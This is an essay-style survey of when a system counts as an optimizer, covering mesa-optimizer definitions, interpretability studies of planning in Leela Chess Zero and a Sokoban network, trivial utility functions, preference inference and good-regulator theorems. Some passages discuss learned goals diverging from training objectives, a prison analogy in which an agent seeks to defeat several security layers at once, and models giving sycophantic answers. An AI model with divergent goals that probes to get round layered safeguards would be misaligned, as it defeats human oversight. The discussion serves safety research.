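Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, draws a line closer to the one between the search and the table. A direct optimizer works out a response afresh in each situation s, by looking for the action a with the highest value U(s, a). An amortized optimizer learns from a set of situations sᵢ and good actions aᵢ. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a function f to minimize

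Σ loss(f_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ).

After training, the system outputs f_θ(s) without evaluating alternatives. "Amortized" refers to spreading the large amount of computation used in training over many uses that each require little.

Unlike the table of moves, a learned function can respond to situations outside its training data, but its performance there depends on how well it generalizes. A direct optimizer can keep improving with more computing time. A chess program that searches the game tree needs only the rules and enough computing power to reach any desired level of play, while an amortized player has to learn from millions of games. Millidge therefore expects that a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior, and that an amortized one will stay closer to it.

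Many systems combine search with learned responses. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, using a learned policy to suggest promising ones and a learned estimate of who is winning to avoid following every line to the end. People also seem to rely on habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and to plan when a problem is new and they can concentrate. For such systems, it is more informative to ask how much their behavior depends on search than whether they search at all.

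Millidge thought powerful search was unlikely to develop within a single pass through the neural networks of 2022, because they mostly had a fixed number of layers and couldn't loop or branch as a tree search does. Others replied that nobody knew what structure a direct optimizer needed.

### Is the definition too narrow?

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett (2019) doubts that people meet the definition of a learned optimizer, although they are supposed to be the standard example, with evolution as the process that produced them. Barnett suspects that people usually consider three or four options at most, so their choices depend mostly on the rules of thumb that suggest those options. It is also unclear whether people compare the options against any explicit objective.

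Barnett's other example is a simple network that plays a game called Chests and Keys, in which going to the nearest key is a good way to get reward. The network might follow a wall until a key comes into view and then move toward it. Its only selection happens at the last step, when it outputs the action with the largest number, though an observer could easily conclude that it was searching for ways to collect keys. If keys no longer led to reward, the network could still collect them competently. The failure that worries Hubinger and colleagues could therefore occur without an internal search.

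One of Hubinger's coauthors largely accepted this criticism and was willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the weaker claim that a system's own goals can differ from the objective that training used to select it. The weaker claim requires some other account of what it means for a system to have goals.

Another reply was that a system's searches can matter even if it doesn't search all the time. Imagine three prisoners. Alice thinks about escaping every waking moment. Carol never plans an escape, although she would walk out if she found an open door. Bob is like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on a way out. Suppose the prison has five independent layers of security that each work 90 percent of the time, so that all five fail together only once in 100,000 occasions. That is enough to hold Carol, but Alice and Bob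 will both look for a way to make all five fail at once, so for someone designing the prison, Bob is much more like Alice than like Carol.

This is a good defense of counting people as optimizers, but it doesn't help with the key-collecting network, which never searches. It also doesn't settle what "explicitly represented" means. Barnett takes an objective to be explicit only if someone could easily extract it, while another participant asked why an objective encoded in a neural network's connections shouldn't count. The answer affects safety research, because a plan to read and check an AI system's objective will fail if the system has no objective in readable form.

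### Looking ahead in a chess network

When Hubinger and colleagues published their definition in 2019, they knew of no clear case of a network that had learned to search without being designed to. Researchers have since looked for one inside trained networks. They often study Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external tree search. The tree search is there by design, so researchers look at whether the network has also learned to search on its own.

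In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the part of Leela's neural network that proposes moves. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it processes each of the 64 squares separately while passing information between them. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't, and looked for traces of the third move, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

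Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the internal values for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If Leela's confidence in the right move fell, those values must have mattered. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest effect of any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

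Two further tests supported the same conclusion. Attention heads are the components of Leela that move information between squares, and one of them often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple program for reading specific information from a network's internal values. It identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

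These results show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play. They found part of one candidate line of play, but did not find scores for competing lines or a stored objective.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though they were weak at that distance. To look for competing candidates, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This suggests the network's choice depends on the later consequences of both lines. Cruz didn't isolate a score for either line, and couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern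 matching.

Leela doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its processing stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the last. Patching and probing found similar evidence of look-ahead in these "forgotten" puzzles and in solved ones. In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quieter move instead.

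The later layers seem to favor safe play. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by shifting the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that Leela had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that generates Leela's training targets. It put an average of 93.1 percent of its weight on the correct move, so the training objective didn't cause the mistakes.

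Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. The network can therefore produce useful scores when someone feeds it each resulting position, but it doesn't choose its move by comparing those scores. This weakens the case for relying on mechanism to predict behavior. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead would have wrongly expected Leela to play the winning move in these puzzles.

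### Planning in Sokoban

The best evidence of a learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers trained a type of network called a DRC to play by rewarding success, without building in a planner or a model of the game. Unlike Leela's network, the DRC is recurrent, which means it feeds its internal values back into itself and can keep working on a problem. Giving it the opening position ten times before it moved raised its success rate by 4.7 percent.

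In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find the network's plans and showed that altering the plans changed its actions. The plans formed in a way that resembled a search working forward and backward at once. During training, they emerged at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

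Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. The network stores its plans in grids of numbers with one number for each square of the maze. A high number in a "right" grid, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It marks short path segments leading away from the boxes and back from the targets.
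2. It extends these segments square by square until they meet or reach an obstacle.
3. It puts negative numbers at obstacles, and these spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two paths conflict, the one with the stronger numbers suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the network's 96 grids as holding plans. Erasing what these grids had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing it in the other 37 grids reduced the rate by 10.5 percent. Erasing it in a random 37 of the plan grids still reduced the rate by 41.3 percent, so the number of grids erased doesn't fully explain the difference. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections through which they compete left both routes active. The researchers also made a network trained on 10-by-10 mazes solve a 40-by-40 one by strengthening the connections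 they had found to extend paths.

The competing paths are the candidates, and the strength of the numbers along each path works roughly like a score. The objective is less clear, because training subtracted 0.1 points for every step the agent took, but the numbers along a path don't reflect its length. Shorter paths tend to win because they connect sooner. If each end grew by one square at a time, a path of 6 squares would connect after 3 rounds and a path of 10 squares after 5. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

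They conclude that the network is a learned optimizer with its own value function, which differs harmlessly from the training reward. That is reasonable if "explicitly represented" can include numbers that spread outward from the targets. On a stricter reading, the preference for short routes isn't a stored objective, because it comes from how fast paths grow, and an investigator who read only the scores would miss it.

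### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, are another proposed example. Given a few pairs of numbers that follow a pattern, a transformer can often continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers do this by running gradient descent on the examples in their input.

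A simplified attention head can make the same prediction as a step of gradient descent without calculating the fitted parameter. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then asks for the value that goes with 3. Gradient descent can fit a rule y = wx, starting from w = 0, with half the sum of squared errors as the objective. The slope of the objective at w = 0 is −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10, so a step of size 0.2 moves w to 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. The attention head instead multiplies each example's x by the new x to measure how relevant the example is, giving 3 and 6. It uses these as weights on the y values and multiplies the total by 0.2, giving 0.2 × (3×2 + 6×4) = 6.

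In a transformer with several such layers, the successive fits could count as candidates, but the calculation never compares alternative values of w or computes the size of the error. The objective is implicit in the formula, so the transformer performs a step of an optimization algorithm without meeting a strict version of the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues add that fitting a line in this way isn't agentic behavior. According to Jenner and colleagues, research of this kind has mostly used simple tasks and models trained for the purpose, and many studies tested behavior without examining the mechanism.

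### Planning in language models

There is less evidence of internal search in large language models. Jenner and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues (2023), who could to some extent predict a model's upcoming words from its internal activations. But the model might not use that information to choose its current word. Taufeeque and colleagues note that researchers' detailed explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, apply only to the prompts they studied. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

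Language models, like Leela, also seem to discard correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues cite Halawi and colleagues (2024), who found that the right answer could be read from intermediate layers, but false examples in the prompt led later layers to override it. Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. These results show that a model can contain a better answer than it gives, but they don't identify a set of scored candidates or a stored objective.

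A search may also be spread over many passes through the network. Millidge points out that a language model reads its own earlier output, so it can use the text as memory. If a model writes down three plans, rates each one and picks the best, the candidates and scores are visible in the text, even if no single pass contains a search. Sandmann and colleagues describe reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, as guiding a search over possible chains. Training then rewards the chains that succeed, which makes the model more likely to produce similar ones directly. In Millidge's terms, the results of direct optimization become amortized, and the model may later need no search for a problem that once required one.

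## Can every system be described as optimizing something?

Each of the four accounts refers to an objective or a target. If an observer may choose any objective, every system maximizes some objective, and calling a system an optimizer does not distinguish it from any other system.

The argument for this is short. A history is a complete record of what a system does and what happens around it. Let h* be the history that occurs, and define

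U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 for every other history.

Any system can be described as maximizing a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else, because the system then gets the maximum utility of 1. For example, a stone that lies on a beach for a century maximizes the function that gives 1 to exactly that century and 0 to any century in which the stone rolled into the sea. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a version of this argument and cites Rohin Shah, who made it in 2018.

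The construction needs a small change to account for chance. In an unpredictable environment, a system with a fixed policy could have several possible histories, so the observer assigns a utility of 1 to every history in which the system follows its policy. The system is then certain to get 1. If the system chooses at random from all its possible actions, every history meets this condition, so the utility function is constant and any other behavior would maximize it equally well.

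This proves that "the system maximizes some utility function over histories" is true however the system behaves. Nobody can use the claim to predict what the system will do, because they would have to know that already to write down the function. By the same reasoning, every system is also a minimizer, since it minimizes 1 − U. But the argument doesn't show that a system maximizes an objective chosen beforehand. For example, a chess program that loses every game maximizes some function of its games, but not its number of wins.

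Shah was replying to coherence arguments, which hold that a system does worse by its own standards if its choices don't fit a utility function. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each improvement. Starting with an apple, they can swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and end up with the same fruit and three cents less. Some people concluded that advanced AI systems, which would avoid such losses, would pursue goals and might therefore be dangerous. Shah objected that this doesn't follow, because a machine that only ever twitched would also maximize a utility function.

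In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah and holds that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect goal-directed behavior. She argues partly that behavior can be incoherent even when an observer can rationalize it. The observer could say that the fruit trader loves trading in circles, but if the trader only cared about fruit, the trader wasted the three cents. This is a fair reply, but it assumes there is a fact about what the trader cares about, apart from what the trader does, and that fact is harder to find than it seems.

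### One choice, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an explanation of behavior into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the planner turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, irrationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts from it.

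Suppose a café offers Ana tea or coffee, and Ana takes the tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational pursuit of R | 1 | 0 | Take the drink with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational pursuit of −R | −1 | 0 | Take the drink with the lowest reward |
| Reflex with no goal | 0 | 0 | Take tea, whatever the rewards |

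A waiter who wants to please Ana should bring tea if she is rational and coffee if she is anti-rational. If her choice was a reflex, either drink will do.

Watching Ana for longer wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and they show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. This ambiguity is worse than the familiar one about the scale of the rewards, which doesn't change which actions are best.

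A mistake here can lead to a large loss. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and the waiter has no idea which drink Ana likes. Bringing the wrong one could produce −1 when the right one would have produced 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no method guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues that every policy risks at least half of the greatest possible loss.

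Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out any of the explanations in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints its planner and reward function. A few lines of code can turn any explanation into the policy by applying the planner to the rewards, and a few more can turn the policy into any of the explanations in the table, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does. If the simplest possible explanation of someone's behavior takes 10,000 bits and these conversions take 50, then each kind of explanation in the table takes at most 10,050. Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic account of someone's goals and biases from the account with both signs reversed, because reversing them takes only a little extra code.

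Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account is much longer than the ones in the table, because it would have to specify the size of every human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for things, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favors the wrong accounts. Their support for the conjecture is mostly qualitative, but the result about reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

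Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is written as "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the conversions to be short. This seems reasonable, although nobody has precisely defined a reasonable language. They conclude that people who judge each other's preferences must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone.

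The choice of description matters less when the system has no mind. A program that picks the move with the highest score and one that picks the move with the lowest cost can be the same program in different notation, and the program has no welfare that would make one notation right. The reflex is a real alternative, though, because, like the table of moves in the counter game, it would keep making the same choices if someone changed the rewards.

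### Thrown stones and persisting systems

In physics, even a thrown stone can seem to optimize. The principle of least action gives a number, called the action, to each path that a stone could take between two points in a fixed time:

S = ∫ (T − V) dt,

where T is the stone's kinetic energy and V its potential energy. The stone takes a path for which small changes leave S the same to first order, and for an ordinary throw this path has the lowest action. If a 1-kilogram stone goes straight up and lands two seconds later, it rises about 5 meters, with an action of roughly −33 joule-seconds. Staying on the ground for two seconds would give 0, and so would rising twice as high along a similar curve. In the 1740s, Pierre Maupertuis took the principle to mean that nature is sparing with action. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that this idea failed on its own mathematics,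 because Leonhard Euler's attempt to make it general required both affirming and denying that action is minimized. As Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, explains, the principle is equivalent to Newton's laws under a wide range of conditions, and Joseph-Louis Lagrange considered it merely a result of the laws of mechanics. Glick gives it a larger role in explanation, but as a constraint on the whole path instead of a goal. The principle also takes the landing point as given. If a gust of wind knocks the stone aside, it follows a new path of least action to somewhere else, which is poor evidence that it was aiming for the original spot.

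The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle describes systems that persist as if they were making inferences. A fish is nearly always in water, so finding it on land has a low probability p and a high surprise, defined as −log p. Free energy is never lower than this surprise, and equals it when the system's implicit guess about its surroundings is as good as possible. A fish that stays in water can therefore be described as if it kept its free energy low by inferring the causes of its sensations. But if the observer gets the probabilities from the states the system usually occupies, a stone that is usually on a beach has low surprise there too. *The eureka fallacy of optimization*, an essay on why people find such explanations satisfying, includes principles about free energy among "wannabe" variational principles, some of which are provable in special cases while others are little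 more than hopes. The essay argues that anyone who explains something as optimization has to show that optimization is happening, which a redescription can't do.

A good fit to the data isn't enough to establish an optimization explanation, even one that makes a substantive claim. In most texts, a few words are very common and the rest are rare, with frequencies that follow a regular curve. The linguist George Zipf thought this happened because people minimize effort when they communicate, and Benoit Mandelbrot expressed the idea mathematically. Herbert Simon then derived similar curves from a random growth process with no purpose. According to *The eureka fallacy of optimization*, both kinds of model still have defenders, and each is probably partly true.

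The essay also shows how a substantive explanation can gradually become trivial. Its author agreed to mentor a young academic and denied doing so for favors, a better CV or a better reputation. A determined theorist could still say that the author was following a norm that had evolved to keep people's commitments in balance. After each denial, the theorist proposes a vaguer objective, until no answer could count against the explanation.

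### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem is more fundamental than badly chosen objectives. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, with an altered version of the mouse-and-cheese example that MacDermott and colleagues used to explain maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In one version there is no cheese, so every route is equally good for finding it and a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without further qualification, any system would count as pursuing any objective it cannot influence. The mouse scores zero on the measure, but they point out that no behavior could score higher. The zero doesn't seem to be a fault in the measure, because the objective doesn't help predict what the mouse does. Observers can't tell whether the mouse wants cheese by watching it where there is none.

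In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer formalizes the situation. If falling in is all that matters, left and right are equally good and the score is zero. If falling in sooner is better and the left-hand route is shorter, a mouse that always goes left gets a positive score. These scores don't contradict each other, because they are for different objectives. The example does reveal a disagreement between two accounts of optimization. Under Flint's definition, the mouse and the black hole together are an optimizing system even though the mouse's choices contribute nothing to the result, because the mouse ends up in the hole from anywhere nearby and despite being pushed around.

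The problem of granularity is harder to solve. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. A tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it within a certain time. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities, for example by replacing the cheese with cream cheese. But there will always be a more specific goal that fits the same tests, such as wanting any cheese except a kind the experimenter hasn't offered.

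Behavior therefore never singles out one objective, but it can rule out many. If a mouse repeatedly ignores the cheese and goes to bread instead, "get to cheese whenever possible" is a bad description of the mouse, however finely we define cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as people state the assumptions behind them and use them only in suitable settings.

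In their example, two mice can each smell the cheese and see which way the other goes. A mouse that heads away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. A model that treats everything outside the mouse as a fixed background can't represent the bluff. Calculating the best strategies for both mice quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) recommends studying mechanisms because inferring agency only from behavior is circular. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained separate classifiers to identify each network's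 task from its weights. The separate classifiers did no better than chance.

Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that networks don't directly encode goals. The evidence is weak, because the weights determine everything a network does. If the two tasks have different correct answers, running a network on examples of both would show which one it had learned. The information would then be in the weights, even if the classifiers couldn't extract it. Researchers did find plans in the Sokoban network.

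### Four choices in a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they argue that an observer can measure it only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four choices:

- **The boundary of the system.** When a person uses a stick to feel their way, the stick could be part of the person or part of the surroundings.
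- **The variables used to find the source of an action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be the source of its own movement. But whether a causal model identifies an agent can depend on which variables the observer puts in it.
- **The goals that count as meaningful.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
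- **The changes that count as adapting.** A fixed rule can give different outputs for different inputs. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

The argument seems right that such choices are needed. The earlier examples of the liver and Deep Blue illustrated the effect of choosing a boundary. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choices arbitrary, but they don't formally define a reference frame or give a proof. They also leave open how to choose a good frame, though they suggest that one way might be to pick frames that help predict or explain behavior. If some frames do this better than others, the choice isn't entirely arbitrary.

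### Leaving out the system's own actions

One way to exclude the trivial utility function is to allow only objectives about the results of the system's actions. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows the effect of this restriction in a world without chance, where only the final state has value.

Suppose a counter is on one of three squares, A, B or C. On each turn, a player can move it to any square or leave it alone, and the player's policy is always to leave it alone. If the counter starts on A, it stays there, so the policy is optimal only if A is at least as valuable as B and C. The same reasoning applies to starting on B or C. All three squares must therefore be equally valuable, in which case every policy is optimal. So no objective that ranks some final squares above others can explain the player's policy.

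The result extends to imperfect play. If the player only has to come within one point of the best possible score, the values of any two squares can differ by at most one point.

The player's policy still maximizes an objective that rewards leaving the counter alone on each turn. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* concludes more generally that a system whose choices conflict can be described as maximizing something, but mostly something close to its own actions. To steer events distant in space or time, a system has to at least roughly maximize something in a less trivial sense.

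The remedy has two limits. First, it requires knowing what the system would do from different starting points, because a single game that begins and ends on A is consistent with valuing A most. Second, actions leave traces in the final state. If someone writes down every move in a notebook, for example, an objective about the notebook's contents can reward any sequence of moves. A commenter on the theorem objected more broadly that everything is an optimizer relative to some way of encoding the world. Another replied that extremely unnatural encodings would be too complex for any physical system to use, but the two didn't agree on how much this rules out.

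### A shopper who breaks the rule

Economists test restricted objectives with a standard method called revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed. Suppose Kim and Lee each spend exactly $10 a week on apples and pears. The hypothesis is that each maximizes an objective that depends only on the amounts of the two fruits, increases with more of either, and stays the same from week to week.

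| | Week 1: apples $1, pears $2 | Week 2: apples $2, pears $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kim buys | 2 apples, 4 pears | 4 apples, 2 pears |
| Cost of what Kim buys in the other week | $8 | $8 |
| Lee buys | 6 apples, 2 pears | 2 apples, 6 pears |
| Cost of what Lee buys in the other week | $14 | $14 |

In week 1, Kim could have bought the week 2 basket for $8 and spent the other $2 on more fruit. If Kim was maximizing, the week 1 basket must be better than the week 2 basket. But in week 2, Kim could have bought the week 1 basket and again had $2 left, so the week 2 basket must also be better than the week 1 basket. No objective of the permitted kind can rank each basket above the other, so these two shopping trips refute the hypothesis for Kim. Lee passes the test because Lee couldn't afford the other week's basket in either week. This doesn't prove that Lee is maximizing anything, but Lee's purchases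 could have failed the test.

The refutation depends on every part of the hypothesis. If the objective may also depend on prices, Kim might like buying whichever fruit is more expensive. If it may change over time, Kim might have stopped liking pears. Kim might also have misread the price tags. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, failing to achieve a goal doesn't mean that the person wanted to fail. A claim of optimization is testable only if it limits both what the objective may depend on and how badly the system may pursue it.

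### Simple objectives and interventions

Another remedy is to penalize complicated objectives. The trivial utility function has to specify an entire history. If a system makes 1,000 unpredictable choices between two options, specifying them takes about 1,000 bits, as many as listing the choices. An objective such as "win at chess" is far shorter. A penalty on complexity therefore eliminates objectives that an observer has built from the behavior.

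A penalty on complexity doesn't rule out simple objectives for simple behavior, since the objective "stay where you are" is short and fits the lectern's behavior. In such cases we have to compare the objective with a mechanical description, as Orseau and colleagues do in their calculation. The penalty also can't determine whether a system is pursuing an objective well or its opposite badly, as the example of Ana and the tea shows.

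The observer can also change the surroundings and check whether the system still succeeds. Suppose a heater is stuck on, and the room settles at 20 degrees when it is 0 degrees outside. While it stays 0 degrees outside, "keep the room at 20 degrees" describes the stuck heater as well as it describes a working thermostat. If the room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, the stuck heater keeps it 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, so when the outside temperature falls to −10, the room falls to 10. A working thermostat would run its heater for longer and, if the heater was powerful enough, keep the room near 20.

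Interventions can't refute every objective. "Stay on" still fits the stuck heater, and an objective that values all outcomes equally fits any behavior. Interventions are useful only if the observer chooses an objective about the room beforehand. They then provide evidence that a single history can't, because they show what the system does when its usual behavior would no longer produce the usual result.

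### Relative but not arbitrary

These remedies all require choices by the observer, so optimization still depends on a reference frame. But a quantity can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometers an hour on a train traveling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Both speeds are facts once we have chosen what to measure against. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency in biology, similarly specifies the scale at which a claim about agency applies and treats the claim as something that evidence could refute.

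Similarly, the stuck heater meets the objective of staying on whatever the weather, although the description "always on" predicts this equally well. If the objective is instead to keep the room at 20 degrees, the heater fails as soon as the weather changes. Observers may disagree about which objective is worth testing, but they can all use a thermometer to check whether the room stays at 20 degrees.

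## Does reliable success show that a system models its surroundings?

A thermometer can show whether a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but not what the thermostat must contain to do so. Flint and Dennett judge a system by what it does, while Hubinger and colleagues judge it by what it computes. These approaches would pick out the same systems if reliable success required a certain inner structure, but they could differ if very different structures can succeed equally well. Dennett expected success in many situations to severely constrain a system's internal structure, but Rajcic and Søgaard stress that different mechanisms can serve the same goal.

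The dispute is usually over whether a system has a world model, meaning internal structure that carries information about the surroundings and helps to produce behavior. Several theorems give conditions under which success requires something like a world model. They define "success" and "model" differently, and how far they settle the dispute depends largely on whether those definitions match what people ordinarily mean.

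### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady by responding to disturbances. If the title were true, we could tell that a reliable regulator was a model of its system without looking inside the regulator.

Conant and Ashby proved the much weaker claim that the simplest good regulator's response is a fixed function of the system's state, which is all they mean by a model. Their regulator sees the exact state and chooses a response, and the two together determine the outcome. A good regulator, by their definition, makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes leaves a room at 19 degrees on cold days and sometimes at 21. It could make the outcome more predictable by always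 producing, on those days, whichever of the two temperatures is more common overall. A good regulator therefore produces the same outcome every time the same state occurs. If its response to that state still varies, it is choosing among responses with identical results, which Conant and Ashby regard as unnecessary complexity.

A fixed function can be trivial. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regulator responding to every state in the same way would meet the definition of a model. The regulator also receives the state as its input, so it doesn't have to infer the state. A wire that passed the state along unchanged would count as a model too.

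A bad outcome can also have low entropy. Suppose that on a tenth of days the wind undoes a street cleaner's work. A cleaner who sweeps every day leaves the street clean 90 percent of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A cleaner who never sweeps leaves it dirty every day, so the entropy is zero, which makes this cleaner the better regulator by Conant and Ashby's standard. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the theorem has inspired many researchers but has little immediate use with neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

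### A model forced by limited memory

John Wentworth published a repaired version in 2021. In it, the regulator receives some evidence about the system, stores a summary and loses the original evidence. It receives its task only after this, and has to respond using the summary. Success means the highest possible expected utility instead of the lowest entropy.

For example, a bag of red and blue marbles is equally likely to be two-thirds red or two-thirds blue. A player draws a marble, puts it back, draws again and writes a note. Later, using only the note, the player decides whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the bag is mostly red. The ticket costs either 30 or 70 cents, and the player learns which only after writing the note.

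| Marbles drawn | Probability that the bag is mostly red | Best choice at 30 cents | Best choice at 70 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two red | 80% | Buy | Buy |
| One of each | 50% | Buy | Refuse |
| Two blue | 20% | Refuse | Refuse |

To choose correctly every time, the player needs at least three different notes, one for each probability. Three are enough, because which color came first doesn't affect the probability. In Wentworth's sense, a note from this smallest set is a model, because it preserves everything the evidence revealed about the bag and nothing else.

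The result depends on the tasks varying. If the ticket always cost 70 cents, two notes would be enough, since the player would refuse it after drawing either one marble of each color or two blue ones. The result also depends on the memory being as small as possible, since a player with plenty of paper could write down both draws in order. Even the smallest note is only part of the model, because it might read "A", "B" or "C", and only the player's rule for using it connects "B" with a probability of 50 percent.

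In a neural network, the training data could correspond to the evidence, the weights to the note, and each new input to the task. This gives a reason to expect networks trained on varied tasks to model the world. But the theorem doesn't prove that any particular network does, because real networks don't perform perfectly and their billions of weights may store more than the minimum.

### How much a controller has to know

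Ear plugs reduce the noise that reaches the ear without responding to it. Noise-canceling headphones also reduce it, but they use information about the sound, which they pick up and cancel by playing an inverted copy. A listener can hear how much this adds by turning the feature off.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, put a limit on how much information about a system's state can improve control of it. The limit first appeared in their paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They compare closed-loop controllers, whose actions depend on the system's state, with open-loop controllers, such as a hand brake, whose actions don't.

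Controllers of these two kinds are easier to remember as sighted and blind. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, A the action and Y the state afterward. The theorem is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A),

where B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. I(X; A) is the mutual information between state and action, the number of bits by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the state.

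In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty, so B is zero. A sighted controller that flips the bit only when it is 1 always leaves it at 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy.

The proof treats a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones. When the controller takes a particular action, it behaves exactly like a blind controller that always takes that action, except that it starts from a narrower range of states. On those occasions it can remove at most B bits. Its only other advantage is this narrowing, which averages I(X; A) bits.

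### The five-bit guessing game

A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random. A player, who may see some of the bits first, guesses the string. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. A good strategy is to copy the visible bits and guess 1 for the rest.

| Bits seen | Chance that the output is 00000 | Output entropy | Entropy removed | Limit from the theorem |
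|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/32 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
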